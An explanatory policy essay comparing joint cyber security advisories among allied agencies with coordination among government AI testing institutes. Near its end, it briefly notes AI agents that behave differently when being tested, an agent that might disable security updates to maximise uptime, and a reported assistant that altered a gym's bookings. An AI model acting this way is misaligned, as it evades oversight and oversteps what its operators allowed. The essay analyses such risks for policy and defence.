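# Joint technical advisories among allied cyber agencies as a template for coordination between AI safety institutes

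## The cyber agencies, the AI institutes and what one might copy from the other

A joint technical advisory, or joint advisory, is a public document in which the cyber security agencies of two or more countries describe a threat or a practice and explain what to do about it. The lead agency drafts the text, gathers comments and sets the release date. The others review the draft and add their names and seals, which officials call co-sealing. The agencies also warn one another of software flaws before the flaws are made public, and many of their governments accept one another's security certificates for IT products.

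Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. These institutes have worked together across borders for about two years, mostly on testing methods. Some belong to the same governments as the cyber agencies, and their subjects overlap because AI models can now find and exploit software flaws. The institutes might therefore be able to adopt the older agencies' working methods, but AI models differ from routers and operating systems in ways that matter more for some of those methods than for others.

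### National cyber security agencies

A national cyber security agency watches for attacks on its country's networks, publishes warnings and advice, helps victims recover and receives reports of software flaws. Outside government networks and some regulated industries, it relies mostly on persuasion, because a company that ignores a warning usually breaks no rule.

Two US agencies appear repeatedly in joint advisories. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates national efforts to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water. It is also responsible for cyber security and emergency communications. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, mainly gathers signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications, but it also secures military and classified government systems.

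Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does much the same work as CISA, but, as ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* points out, it is a division of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence service. Australia, Canada and New Zealand follow the British pattern. The Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (hence "ASD's ACSC"), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, and New Zealand's own NCSC (NCSC-NZ) is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau. These four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that grew out of a 1946 British–American agreement.

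Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) have both co-sealed advisories with the Five Eyes agencies. Neither is an intelligence service. The BSI answers to the interior ministry, and the NCO belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat.

An agency's place in government affects what it can share. A cyber agency inside an intelligence service has staff with security clearances, secure channels and long practice with originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a piece of information decides whether anyone may pass it on. It also has colleagues whose job is to break into foreign systems, and they may prefer that a flaw stay unreported.

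### Government AI institutes

Here, "AI institute" means any government body that evaluates advanced AI models, whatever its official title. An evaluation is a structured test, under stated conditions, of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in without human help.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of such institutes to Britain. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which it announced in November, the month of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies with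 a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The main exception is the EU AI Office, which opened in early 2024 and both runs evaluations and regulates AI across the European market. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and Canada and South Korea announced institutes during 2024.

Because the institutes lack regulatory power, in most countries they see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, said in 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Those commitments were voluntary, and a developer that dislikes how an institute handles its secrets can stop cooperating.

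Both founding institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a government statement in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its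 official page, *AI Security Institute*.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced a plan to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

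The centre's current mandate appears on its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last duty makes CAISSI an awkward partner for some of its counterparts, such as the EU AI Office, because it is meant to work with that office on science while resisting rules the office may be writing.

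The centre is also small and, as of late 2026, unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money.

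ABC News also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. On 24 November 2026 the centre did ask for public comment on a draft document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance in making a weapon.) But a draft on how to run a test does not replace test results for named models, which Congress was asking about and a foreign institute would most want to see.

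### The Network

The institutes' common body began with the Seoul Statement of Intent, which ten countries and the EU signed at a summit in May 2024. The statement suggested that members might coordinate research, share information and develop evaluations together, but it set no specific goals or mechanisms, as CSIS noted at the time. Italy and Germany had signed it and looked like possible members, but the membership list that the US government confirmed in September left them both out and included Kenya.

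The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the American institute was the first chair (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*). The network's mission statement names research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It commits members to little, since they only "plan to work towards" common testing practices and may share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate".

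In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government described the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026 and marked the completion of their first best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

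The Network and the Five Eyes have different members. New Zealand is not in the Network, and Germany takes part only through the EU. Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to it on the same terms as Britain and the United States, although they are outside the Five Eyes. Using the cyber agencies' methods in the Network would therefore mean using them among a different set of governments, with less shared history of keeping one another's secrets.

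### Four tasks to compare

Cyber agencies do three main things together, and each has a fairly close match in AI.

The cyber agencies write guidance. AI institutes can do this too, and can support it with joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run the same evaluation and compare methods and results.

The cyber agencies share findings in confidence, usually through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a software flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes it once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The agreed silence before publication is called an embargo. The equivalent for AI would be for an institute to tell a foreign counterpart what it found in a model before release, or to help the counterpart get access to the model itself.

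They also recognise one another's certificates. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a laboratory tests a product such as a smart card and a national body certifies it. Many other countries then accept the certificate, within limits, without repeating the work. For AI, such mutual recognition would mean accepting another country's evaluation of a model.

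Incident reporting is a fourth task. Unlike the others, it relies on information from companies and users after something has gone wrong, whereas evaluations are used to find problems beforehand. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, though legal definitions vary by jurisdiction.

| Task | Among cyber agencies | Among AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
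| Writing guidance | Joint advisories | Joint guidance on AI and joint testing exercises |
| Sharing in confidence | Vulnerability reports under embargo | Evaluation results and model access before release |
| Recognising each other's work | Common Criteria certificates | Another country's evaluation of a model |
| Reporting incidents | Reports of attacks | Reports of AI incidents |

People who work on the Network have wanted most of this from the start. Before the first meeting, The Future Society, a think tank, argued for shared knowledge, protocols for data-sharing and emergency communication when AI systems fail, and mutual recognition of evaluations. But its *Safer together* (2024) warned that if institutes specialise and come to depend on one another, a diplomatic dispute could cut one of them off from safety work it no longer does itself.

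### When a practice transfers

If cyber agencies do something successfully, that is weak evidence that AI institutes could too. A practice transfers if the conditions that make it work also hold for AI. The four most important conditions are that participants have the same thing to describe, someone can act on the warning, disclosure does little harm to whoever discloses, and participants trust that the information will not leak.

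Agencies need a shared object so they can be sure they are talking about the same thing. If an advisory names a router, a software version and a flaw, engineers in Ottawa and Canberra can each check a device and get the same answer. AI models are harder to specify. A developer can change a model without changing its name, and test results depend on the instructions, tools and settings the tester chose. NIST acknowledged that small differences in method could affect the results even in the Network's first joint exercise. A model is also often only one part of a product, and how to test the whole system was still an open question after the San Diego meeting, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

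A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. When a router has a flaw, the manufacturer writes a patch and the owners install it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it or restrict who may use it, though most institutes can only ask the developer to do so. Warnings are less useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, but people who had already downloaded it could keep it regardless of what the assessment found.

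Disclosure has to carry little risk for the discloser. Once most owners have patched a flaw in their routers, publishing its details causes the manufacturer some embarrassment but gives attackers little help. A detailed account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack stays dangerous for much longer, because it may work as instructions whether or not the developer fixes the model. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive datasets and techniques for bypassing safeguards, which the AI Security Institute calls "selective disclosure". That seems sensible for publication, but it leaves open how much institutes should tell each other in private.

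Sharing also depends on trust. An agency that tells another about an unpatched flaw will hesitate to do so again if the information leaks to attackers. The Five Eyes have had decades to build the habits and secure channels that prevent such leaks. The Network is young, and its members have conflicting roles. An American developer might gladly show CAISI an unreleased model but object to the results reaching the EU AI Office, which regulates that developer. Passing the findings to a fellow member could be enough to break the developer's trust, even if they went no further.

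The alliance may matter more than these conditions when the Five Eyes agencies share secrets, since their governments already trusted one another. It explains public guidance less well, because Germany and Japan have signed advisories without belonging to the partnership. A public document contains little that could leak, so writing one together requires much less trust than sharing an unpatched flaw. Mutual recognition depends more on the shared object, because a certificate is of little use abroad if nobody there can tell which version of the product the laboratory tested.

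A condition that is not met today may be met later. Security tools once used different names for the same software flaw, so in 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit, began a public list that gave each known flaw a single identifier.

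## Writing a joint cyber advisory

NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), a joint advisory from July, uses MITRE's numbers to identify two flaws in Cisco equipment. The agencies still have to agree on everything else, including who drafts the document, whom it blames and who signs it. They say little about how they reach agreement, so most of what outsiders know comes from the published documents and occasional remarks by officials.

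### Threat advisories and good-practice guidance

A threat advisory describes how particular attackers get in, what traces they leave and how to keep them out. Good-practice guidance explains how to set up or maintain something securely against any attacker. The agencies sometimes publish the two together. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI released an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into American critical infrastructure. With it they released a general guide to "living off the land", the practice of attacking a computer with tools already installed on it. Both documents listed the same additional co-authors (CISA, 2024).

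Guidance is easier to write jointly because nobody has to declassify intelligence or accuse a government. The partners can also divide the work. In a set of guides on edge devices (routers, firewalls and other equipment that faces the internet), Canada led the one on security considerations, Britain the one on forensic monitoring and Australia two on mitigation, according to CISA. Some guides have few authors, such as the July 2026 guide to running a vulnerability disclosure programme, which CISA wrote with only four partners: the NSA, the British and Dutch cyber security centres, and JPCERT/CC, which coordinates incident response in Japan. The agencies' joint publications on AI are also guidance.

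Threat advisories involve harder choices, and one from April 2026 illustrates most of them.

### The April 2026 advisory on covert networks

NCSC-UK's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) came out on 23 April under the names of sixteen agencies from ten countries. Chinese hackers used to buy or rent their own servers, but NCSC-UK believes that most now hide by sending their attacks through "covert networks" of hijacked devices. These are mainly home and small-office routers, along with web cameras and video recorders.

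The attacker connects to an entry point, typically a rented server. The network relays the traffic through several hijacked devices, the last of which is usually in the same region as the target. To the victim, the connection can look like ordinary household broadband. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, controlled one such network, Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

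Many companies defend themselves by blocking internet addresses that attackers have used before. That works badly against a covert network, because devices constantly join and leave it and several hacking groups may share it. Security specialists call this problem "IOC extinction" because the indicators of compromise (IOCs), the traces that defenders search for, disappear about as fast as anyone finds them.

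NCSC-UK and its partners tell defenders to learn what normal traffic looks like and question whatever departs from it. They advise every organisation to map the devices at the edge of its network and record what usually connects to them, especially through the virtual private network (VPN) that staff use to log in remotely. A company that doesn't expect connections from home broadband can then treat any it sees as suspicious. The agencies also recommend continually updated threat feeds and, for remote logins, a second proof of identity besides the password.

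Larger or more exposed organisations should accept VPN connections only from approved addresses, check details such as location and time zone, and require a certificate from each machine. The few that have their own threat-hunting teams should track each covert network as a threat in its own right, looking for connections from home routers and mapping new nodes as they appear.

The July advisory deals with a cruder attack. Hackers from Center 16, a signals intelligence unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), scan the internet for routers that accept a default password for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment remotely. They then instruct each router to copy its configuration to a file and send it to a server they control. Because the method barely changes, the NSA and its partners could tell defenders exactly what to look for. Their main advice is to switch off a Cisco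 feature called Smart Install, move to the newest version of SNMP, replace weak passwords and retire devices that no longer receive updates.

| | Covert networks, April 2026 | Routers, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First-named agency | NCSC-UK | NSA |
| Signatories | 16 agencies, 10 countries | 19 agencies, 13 countries |
| Countries beyond the Five Eyes | Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Sweden |
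| Attackers | "China-nexus" hackers, with one company named | Center 16 of the FSB |
| Technical detail | General layout of a covert network | File names, port numbers, two numbered flaws |

### Deciding to write one, and who leads

Agencies usually start work on a focused warning when company reports and classified intelligence both point to attacks in progress, according to SC Media's *Joint alerts are the flip side of persistent engagement strategy*, which covered a talk by Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cyber security director. The first joint advisory on Volt Typhoon, in May 2023, fits that description. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that the NSA's private-sector partners had flagged the group's behaviour. A need for clearer guidance can also prompt an advisory. Joyce said the American agencies had written advice on VPNs because there was so much material online and people needed clear criteria.

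The covert networks advisory took longer to develop. Mandiant, an American security company, described such networks publicly in May 2024. That September, the NCSC and its partners identified Integrity Technology Group as the operator of one, according to Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026). The joint advisory followed nineteen months later and cites no particular event as its cause. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said it "consolidates insights and proactive advice" from the international cyber security community. It seems that a pattern of attacks prompted the agencies to bring scattered knowledge together.

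There is also no public explanation of why Britain led. But the lead agency clearly influences the text. Nearly all the further reading in the April advisory is on the NCSC's website, and the advisory refers small organisations in every signatory country to a British toolkit. The July advisory recommends free scanning services for American organisations, and its list of resources covers only the United States and Canada. Partners can partly make up for this by publishing their own notices. In April, for example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Joint guidance on defending against the People's Republic of China-linked covert networks*, which directs readers to related advisories.

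### What to reveal and whom to name

Originator control applies to any intelligence in a draft, so whoever supplied it can veto publication. More detail helps defenders find an intruder but also shows the intruder what the agencies can see. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends that governments accusing another state give enough evidence to be convincing but strategically withhold some.

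Agencies can ease the conflict by relying on what companies and courts have already made public. NCSC-UK cites Mandiant's post and American announcements about operations against two covert networks, and attributes the advisory's information to "NCSC and industry sources". Readers can check the information from industry, but the central claim, that most Chinese hacking groups now use these networks, rests on the NCSC's own judgment, and the advisory does not give the evidence for it.

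The drafters also have to keep the document short. "We can write 50 pages easily," Joyce said, adding that it was much harder to produce something readers could act on. A common vocabulary helps defenders in different countries match an attack technique to their own records, so both 2026 advisories label the attackers' methods with codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of such techniques.

No comparable standard exists for the names of hacking groups. The July advisory lists six names that security companies use for activity by Center 16, including Berserk Bear and Static Tundra, and warns that these may not exactly match the activity the agencies mean. In an August 2025 advisory that named several Chinese companies, NSA (2025) could say only that the activity it described "partially overlaps" with what the industry calls Salt Typhoon.

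Officials who favour naming the attacking state argue that exposure hinders the attackers. Brett Leatherman, the FBI's head of cyber, said that publicity had forced Chinese hackers to pull back and give up methods they had been using, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful'*. Naming the attacker also helps organisations judge whether they are likely targets. A power company, for example, has more reason to worry about a group that prepares sabotage than about one that steals trade secrets.

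But defenders can usually fix the problem without knowing who caused it. NSA noted that the July measures should also stop other hackers who use similar methods, including Salt Typhoon. Naming a state also requires stronger evidence and political approval, and some governments may not want to sign. *Calling Out Russia* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025) describes how France generally refused for years to name foreign governments behind cyber attacks. Its cyber security agency, ANSSI, signed the July advisory on Russia but not the April one on China. France may have been cautious about China, or it may have had little to add.

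An advisory can link attacks to a country without naming its government as responsible. The April advisory uses the term "China-nexus", which can cover private companies as well as state hackers, so a signatory need not take a position on who ordered each attack.

### Review, seals and release

Companies contributed to the April advisory through the Cyber League, a group in which NCSC-UK works with industry experts. In the executive summary, NCSC-UK says that it and the League developed the advice "in conjunction with the co-sealing agencies". The partner agencies therefore did more than lend their names, though how much more is unclear. Company involvement is common in the United States too. In *United in Cyber Defense*, Greene, who was then in charge of cyber security at CISA, says that a 2024 advisory on flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products included input from several companies.

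An agency's seal on an advisory can mean different things. interface's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that governments sometimes make their own assessment before supporting another state's accusation and sometimes do not. Readers of an advisory cannot tell whether an agency made its own assessment before adding its seal. The July document lists its signatories together as "authoring and co-sealing agencies", without marking which agencies had which role.

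An accusation with many signatories is harder to dismiss as one country's opinion. After a large group of governments criticised China's hacking in July 2021, Carnegie Endowment (2021) welcomed the move from a mostly American perspective to "a broader consensus". But each additional agency must read the draft and may ask for changes, which can delay the document or weaken its wording. Public evidence for such delays is thin. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* reports that governments made no joint attribution that year for any incident targeting the EU, but it attributes the lack of coordination to the complexity of the threats, which is not quite the same as difficulty agreeing on a text.

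An agency in a hurry can publish alone and seek signatures later. The FBI published its own notice about Center 16's attacks in August 2025, and the joint advisory added technical detail eleven months afterwards. Waiting for consensus probably did little harm in that case, since the two flaws dated from 2008 and 2018 and the NSA had warned about Smart Install in 2017. Waiting would be much riskier with a flaw that attackers had just discovered.

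The agencies publish a joint advisory almost simultaneously. NSA (2026) announced the April advisory on 23 April. NCSC-NZ's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) went up at 9:30 a.m. on 24 April in New Zealand, which was the evening of 23 April in London.

Governments also time advisories to coincide with other measures. The router advisory came out on the day Britain and the EU blamed Center 16 for a failed attack on Poland's power grid, and CISA added one of the two Cisco flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the same day, according to Nextgov's *Russian hackers exploit weak router security to breach critical infrastructure*. Earlier, in April 2026, police in several countries disrupted a different Russian hacking group's network of hijacked routers, and the FBI published a notice about the group soon afterwards. NSA (2026) co-sealed that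 notice. An agency that published early might have tipped off the hackers before the police were ready.

Agencies can publish again if they learn more. By February 2024 they had concluded that the activity they described in May 2023 was part of a broader Volt Typhoon campaign, according to CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. They followed that advisory with a fact sheet for executives, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Joint fact sheet for critical infrastructure leaders on Volt Typhoon activity*. Covert networks change too quickly for repeated updates to work well. NCSC-UK described the networks' general structure because a detailed account of every known network "would immediately be out of date".

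### Who signs with whom

CISA now normally publishes its advisories jointly with other agencies. Greene wrote that CISA and its partners had jointly sealed over 90% of its advisories in 2024, and named the Czech Republic, Poland, Ukraine, Estonia, Finland and Sweden among the new co-sealing countries. But "partners" can include the FBI and the NSA, so an advisory sealed only by these three American agencies would presumably count toward the 90%.

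*Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) examines which agencies sign advisories together. CISA issued fourteen joint advisories between November 2024 and August 2025, and the researchers chose nine to cover a range of threats and signatories. They then drew a network that links every pair of agencies that signed the same advisory. An advisory with 16 signatories, like the one on covert networks, would produce 120 ties. The network for the nine advisories has 41 agencies and 442 ties, some of which represent more than one shared advisory.

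CISA and the FBI are the hubs, since they signed all nine advisories and so had ties to all 40 other agencies. The NSA, Britain's NCSC and Australia's ACSC had 38 partners each. CISA and the FBI are also the main bridges, meaning that they most often lie on the shortest path between agencies that never signed together. Their score on this measure, called betweenness, is 0.201, about twice the 0.106 of the NSA, NCSC and ACSC, which the researchers describe as bridges.

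Some of this follows from the method. The researchers took their advisories from CISA's archive, which they acknowledge favours American agencies. Once CISA has a tie to every other agency, no two agencies can be more than two steps apart. The average distance of 1.46 steps, which Canbaz and colleagues offer as a sign of an efficient network, is the average of 442 pairs at one step and the remaining 378 at two.

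They were also surprised that Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, and Dutch military intelligence had more partners than Canada's Cyber Centre, 32 against 29. A few documents with long signatory lists could explain this. Canada's agency had the higher total with repeated signatures included, 47 against 39, which suggests that it signed more often but in smaller groups. With only nine advisories, one large document can change the ranking considerably.

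The study shows that a small group of agencies repeatedly signed together and that several European services joined them, but the signatures alone don't show who wrote the text, who supplied the intelligence or who only approved the final draft. Canbaz and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with advisories from other countries' archives. An analysis of a British archive containing the April advisory might well place the NCSC at the centre.

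*Re-ordering accountability* (2026), a Bar-Ilan University study, covers the narrower subject of joint public attribution, in which two or more states publicly name the same attacker. It identifies twenty cases between 2015 and 2025 in the European Repository of Cyber Incidents and distinguishes four ways of coordinating: synchronised national statements, endorsements by an alliance or regional body, joint technical advisories, and joint packages of action.

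Governments criticised China in separate statements in July 2021. On the 19th, the EU issued its own declaration and Japan published its own assessment of a Chinese group for the first time, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *The 19th of July* describes. Each government could choose its own words, which a joint advisory does not allow.

Endorsements by an alliance were the most common of the four, but joint technical advisories became more frequent. Early accusations mostly concerned disruptive attacks linked to Russia, while Chinese espionage and intrusions into critical infrastructure became more prominent from 2023. With only twenty cases in eleven years, a handful of decisions by a few governments could produce either trend. Attribution is also only part of what advisories are for, and many of them concern criminal gangs or bad configurations and accuse no government.

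### Whether defenders act on advisories

Officials are confident that advisories work. Kristina Walter of the NSA said that after the 2024 Volt Typhoon advisory, owners of critical infrastructure told the agencies they had found the group in their systems and asked for help. Her account is plausible, and it is better evidence than a count of downloads. But The Record does not report how many owners did this, and Walter was defending the NSA's own work.

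The July advisory is less encouraging. It repeats the NSA's 2017 advice to disable Smart Install and describes Russian hackers still getting in through default passwords after more than a decade. At least some router owners had not acted on nine years of warnings. It is harder to know how many others did, because fixed routers do not appear in intrusion reports.

The best measurements concern CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a flaw to this list if it has an identifier, a fix is available and there is evidence that attackers are trying to exploit it. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) is based on internet scans by the security company Bitsight, covering more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the listed flaws. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw, compared with 621 days for other flaws.

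Part of that gap is due to severity. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and people fix critical flaws sooner anyway. Comparing flaws of the same severity, Edwards found that organisations fixed critical ones 2.6 times faster if they were on the list, and high-severity ones 1.8 times faster. The list made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

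Even these figures probably overstate the list's effect. A flaw is listed because somebody is exploiting it, and companies may hear about the attacks from the manufacturer or the press before they look at CISA's website. Bitsight's separate analysis, *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month*, reports much faster repairs for flaws that CISA and similar bodies cover in their alerts, but that is also a correlation and has the same problem.

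Legal orders seem to help further. CISA's list came with a directive that gave federal agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw, which was only advisory for everyone else. Edwards found that federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time, an absolute difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

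The directive carried no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, but agencies did have to report their progress. That may have been enough to make them give a flaw higher priority. Federal agencies also differ from private companies in their staff, budgets and equipment, so the directive may not account for the whole difference. In June, CISA (2026) replaced the approach with a directive that requires fast repairs for the riskiest flaws and lets agencies postpone the rest. Edwards's figures predate that change.

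A warning does little for owners who cannot follow it. Factories and power plants often run equipment that they cannot easily stop to update. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, found that most flaws on CISA's list could affect such equipment, but that only 13% of the entries offered an alternative to installing the patch. Patching in general has also slowed, with the median time rising from 32 to 43 days according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as summarised in Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. The number of flaws has been growing too, so the slowdown is weak evidence of whether advisories have lost their effect.

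None of this measures the effect of signing an advisory jointly, because CISA runs the list alone and the directives bind only American federal agencies. Any effect of a Swedish or Japanese signature would have to be measured among defenders in Sweden or Japan. The 2026 advisories offer one possible test, since Sweden signed the July document and Germany did not. A researcher with data like Bitsight's could compare how many Swedish and German organisations switched off Smart Install in the following months. Sweden might have signed because it was already more worried about Russian hackers, so the researcher would also need to compare earlier trends.

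### What the extra seals are for

Critics of long signatory lists complain that the extra seals add authority but no information, which seems largely right for the April advisory. An engineer gets the same instructions whether one agency signed it or sixteen. The advisory attributes its information only to the NCSC and industry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Spanish or Japanese agency contributed evidence of its own.

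Authority still helps agencies that depend on persuasion. A company in Tallinn may take a warning more seriously if Estonia's own agency has signed it. The July advisory also lists contacts for reporting intrusions in many of the signatory countries, which a purely American document would probably have left out.

The argument is weaker when the seals are supposed to show that an accusation is true. Nineteen seals would be more convincing if every agency had examined the evidence than if eighteen had relied on the NSA's assessment, but the present format doesn't show which happened. The agencies could easily fix this by stating beside each name whether that agency supplied evidence, checked the findings or only endorsed the advice. An agency worried that this would reveal too much about its intelligence could choose the vaguest label.

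## Writing joint guidance on AI and testing models together

Cyber agencies began writing joint guidance on AI a year before the AI institutes published their first joint test. The agencies' guidance covers how to secure AI systems and withstand attackers who use them, while the institutes' joint work covers how to test models.

### What the cyber agencies have written

The oldest of the joint documents is a set of guidelines that Britain's NCSC and America's CISA developed with industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. Agencies from 18 countries backed the guidelines when they came out in November 2023, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). That is more countries than signed either of the 2026 advisories on Chinese and Russian hackers. The guidelines are mainly for providers, the companies that build an AI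 system from scratch or on top of someone else's model. They aim for AI systems that, like a secure payroll system, work as intended, stay available and do not reveal sensitive data to the wrong people.

In 2026 the agencies issued guidance on AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as email or a database, without a person approving each step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists six agencies from the Five Eyes countries. Australia probably led the work, since NSA (2026) announced on 30 April that it was joining the Australian agency to release the document.

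The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the way agents and tools connect, and the difficulty of tracing who or what caused an action. In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses inherits all of that access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent.

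Most of the remedies are familiar, such as narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The agencies label each block of advice for developers, vendors or operators, so readers can find the part that applies to them. Overall, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

The agencies justify this approach by arguing that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and belong within existing security frameworks. The approach works well for stolen credentials but less well for the behaviour risks, where there may be no attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart, and some agents behave differently when they are being tested. In a short passage near the end, the agencies concede that the results of current agent evaluations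 can change with small differences in wording, and that these evaluations capture only part of real conditions. They ask researchers to develop better evaluations and share the findings.

The heads of the same six Five Eyes cyber security agencies addressed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement of 22 June, to a different audience, boards and executives. They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months, and asked leaders to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents. The agencies described these actions as "not new".

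The statement names no models and reports no tests, and journalists linked it to different models. CyberScoop took it to be about capabilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026), which called the statement light on details, mentioned Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The agencies may well have had their own evidence, since New Zealand's centre was using frontier models and working with their providers, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. But readers cannot tell whether the forecast of "months" came from tests, company briefings or extrapolation.

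One practical advantage of general guidance is that it is ready when something happens. On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and had removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a reminder that the Australian agency had issued by the next day, which referred back to the agent guidance. Because that guidance already existed, the agency did not need to negotiate a new text with five partners.

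In these documents, the agencies mostly treat AI as either a system to secure or a tool attackers can use. They do not say what any particular model can do, which would be the AI institutes' subject.

### The first joint test, November 2024

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. The United States helped lead the first and took part in neither of the others.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
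|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four, all unnamed |
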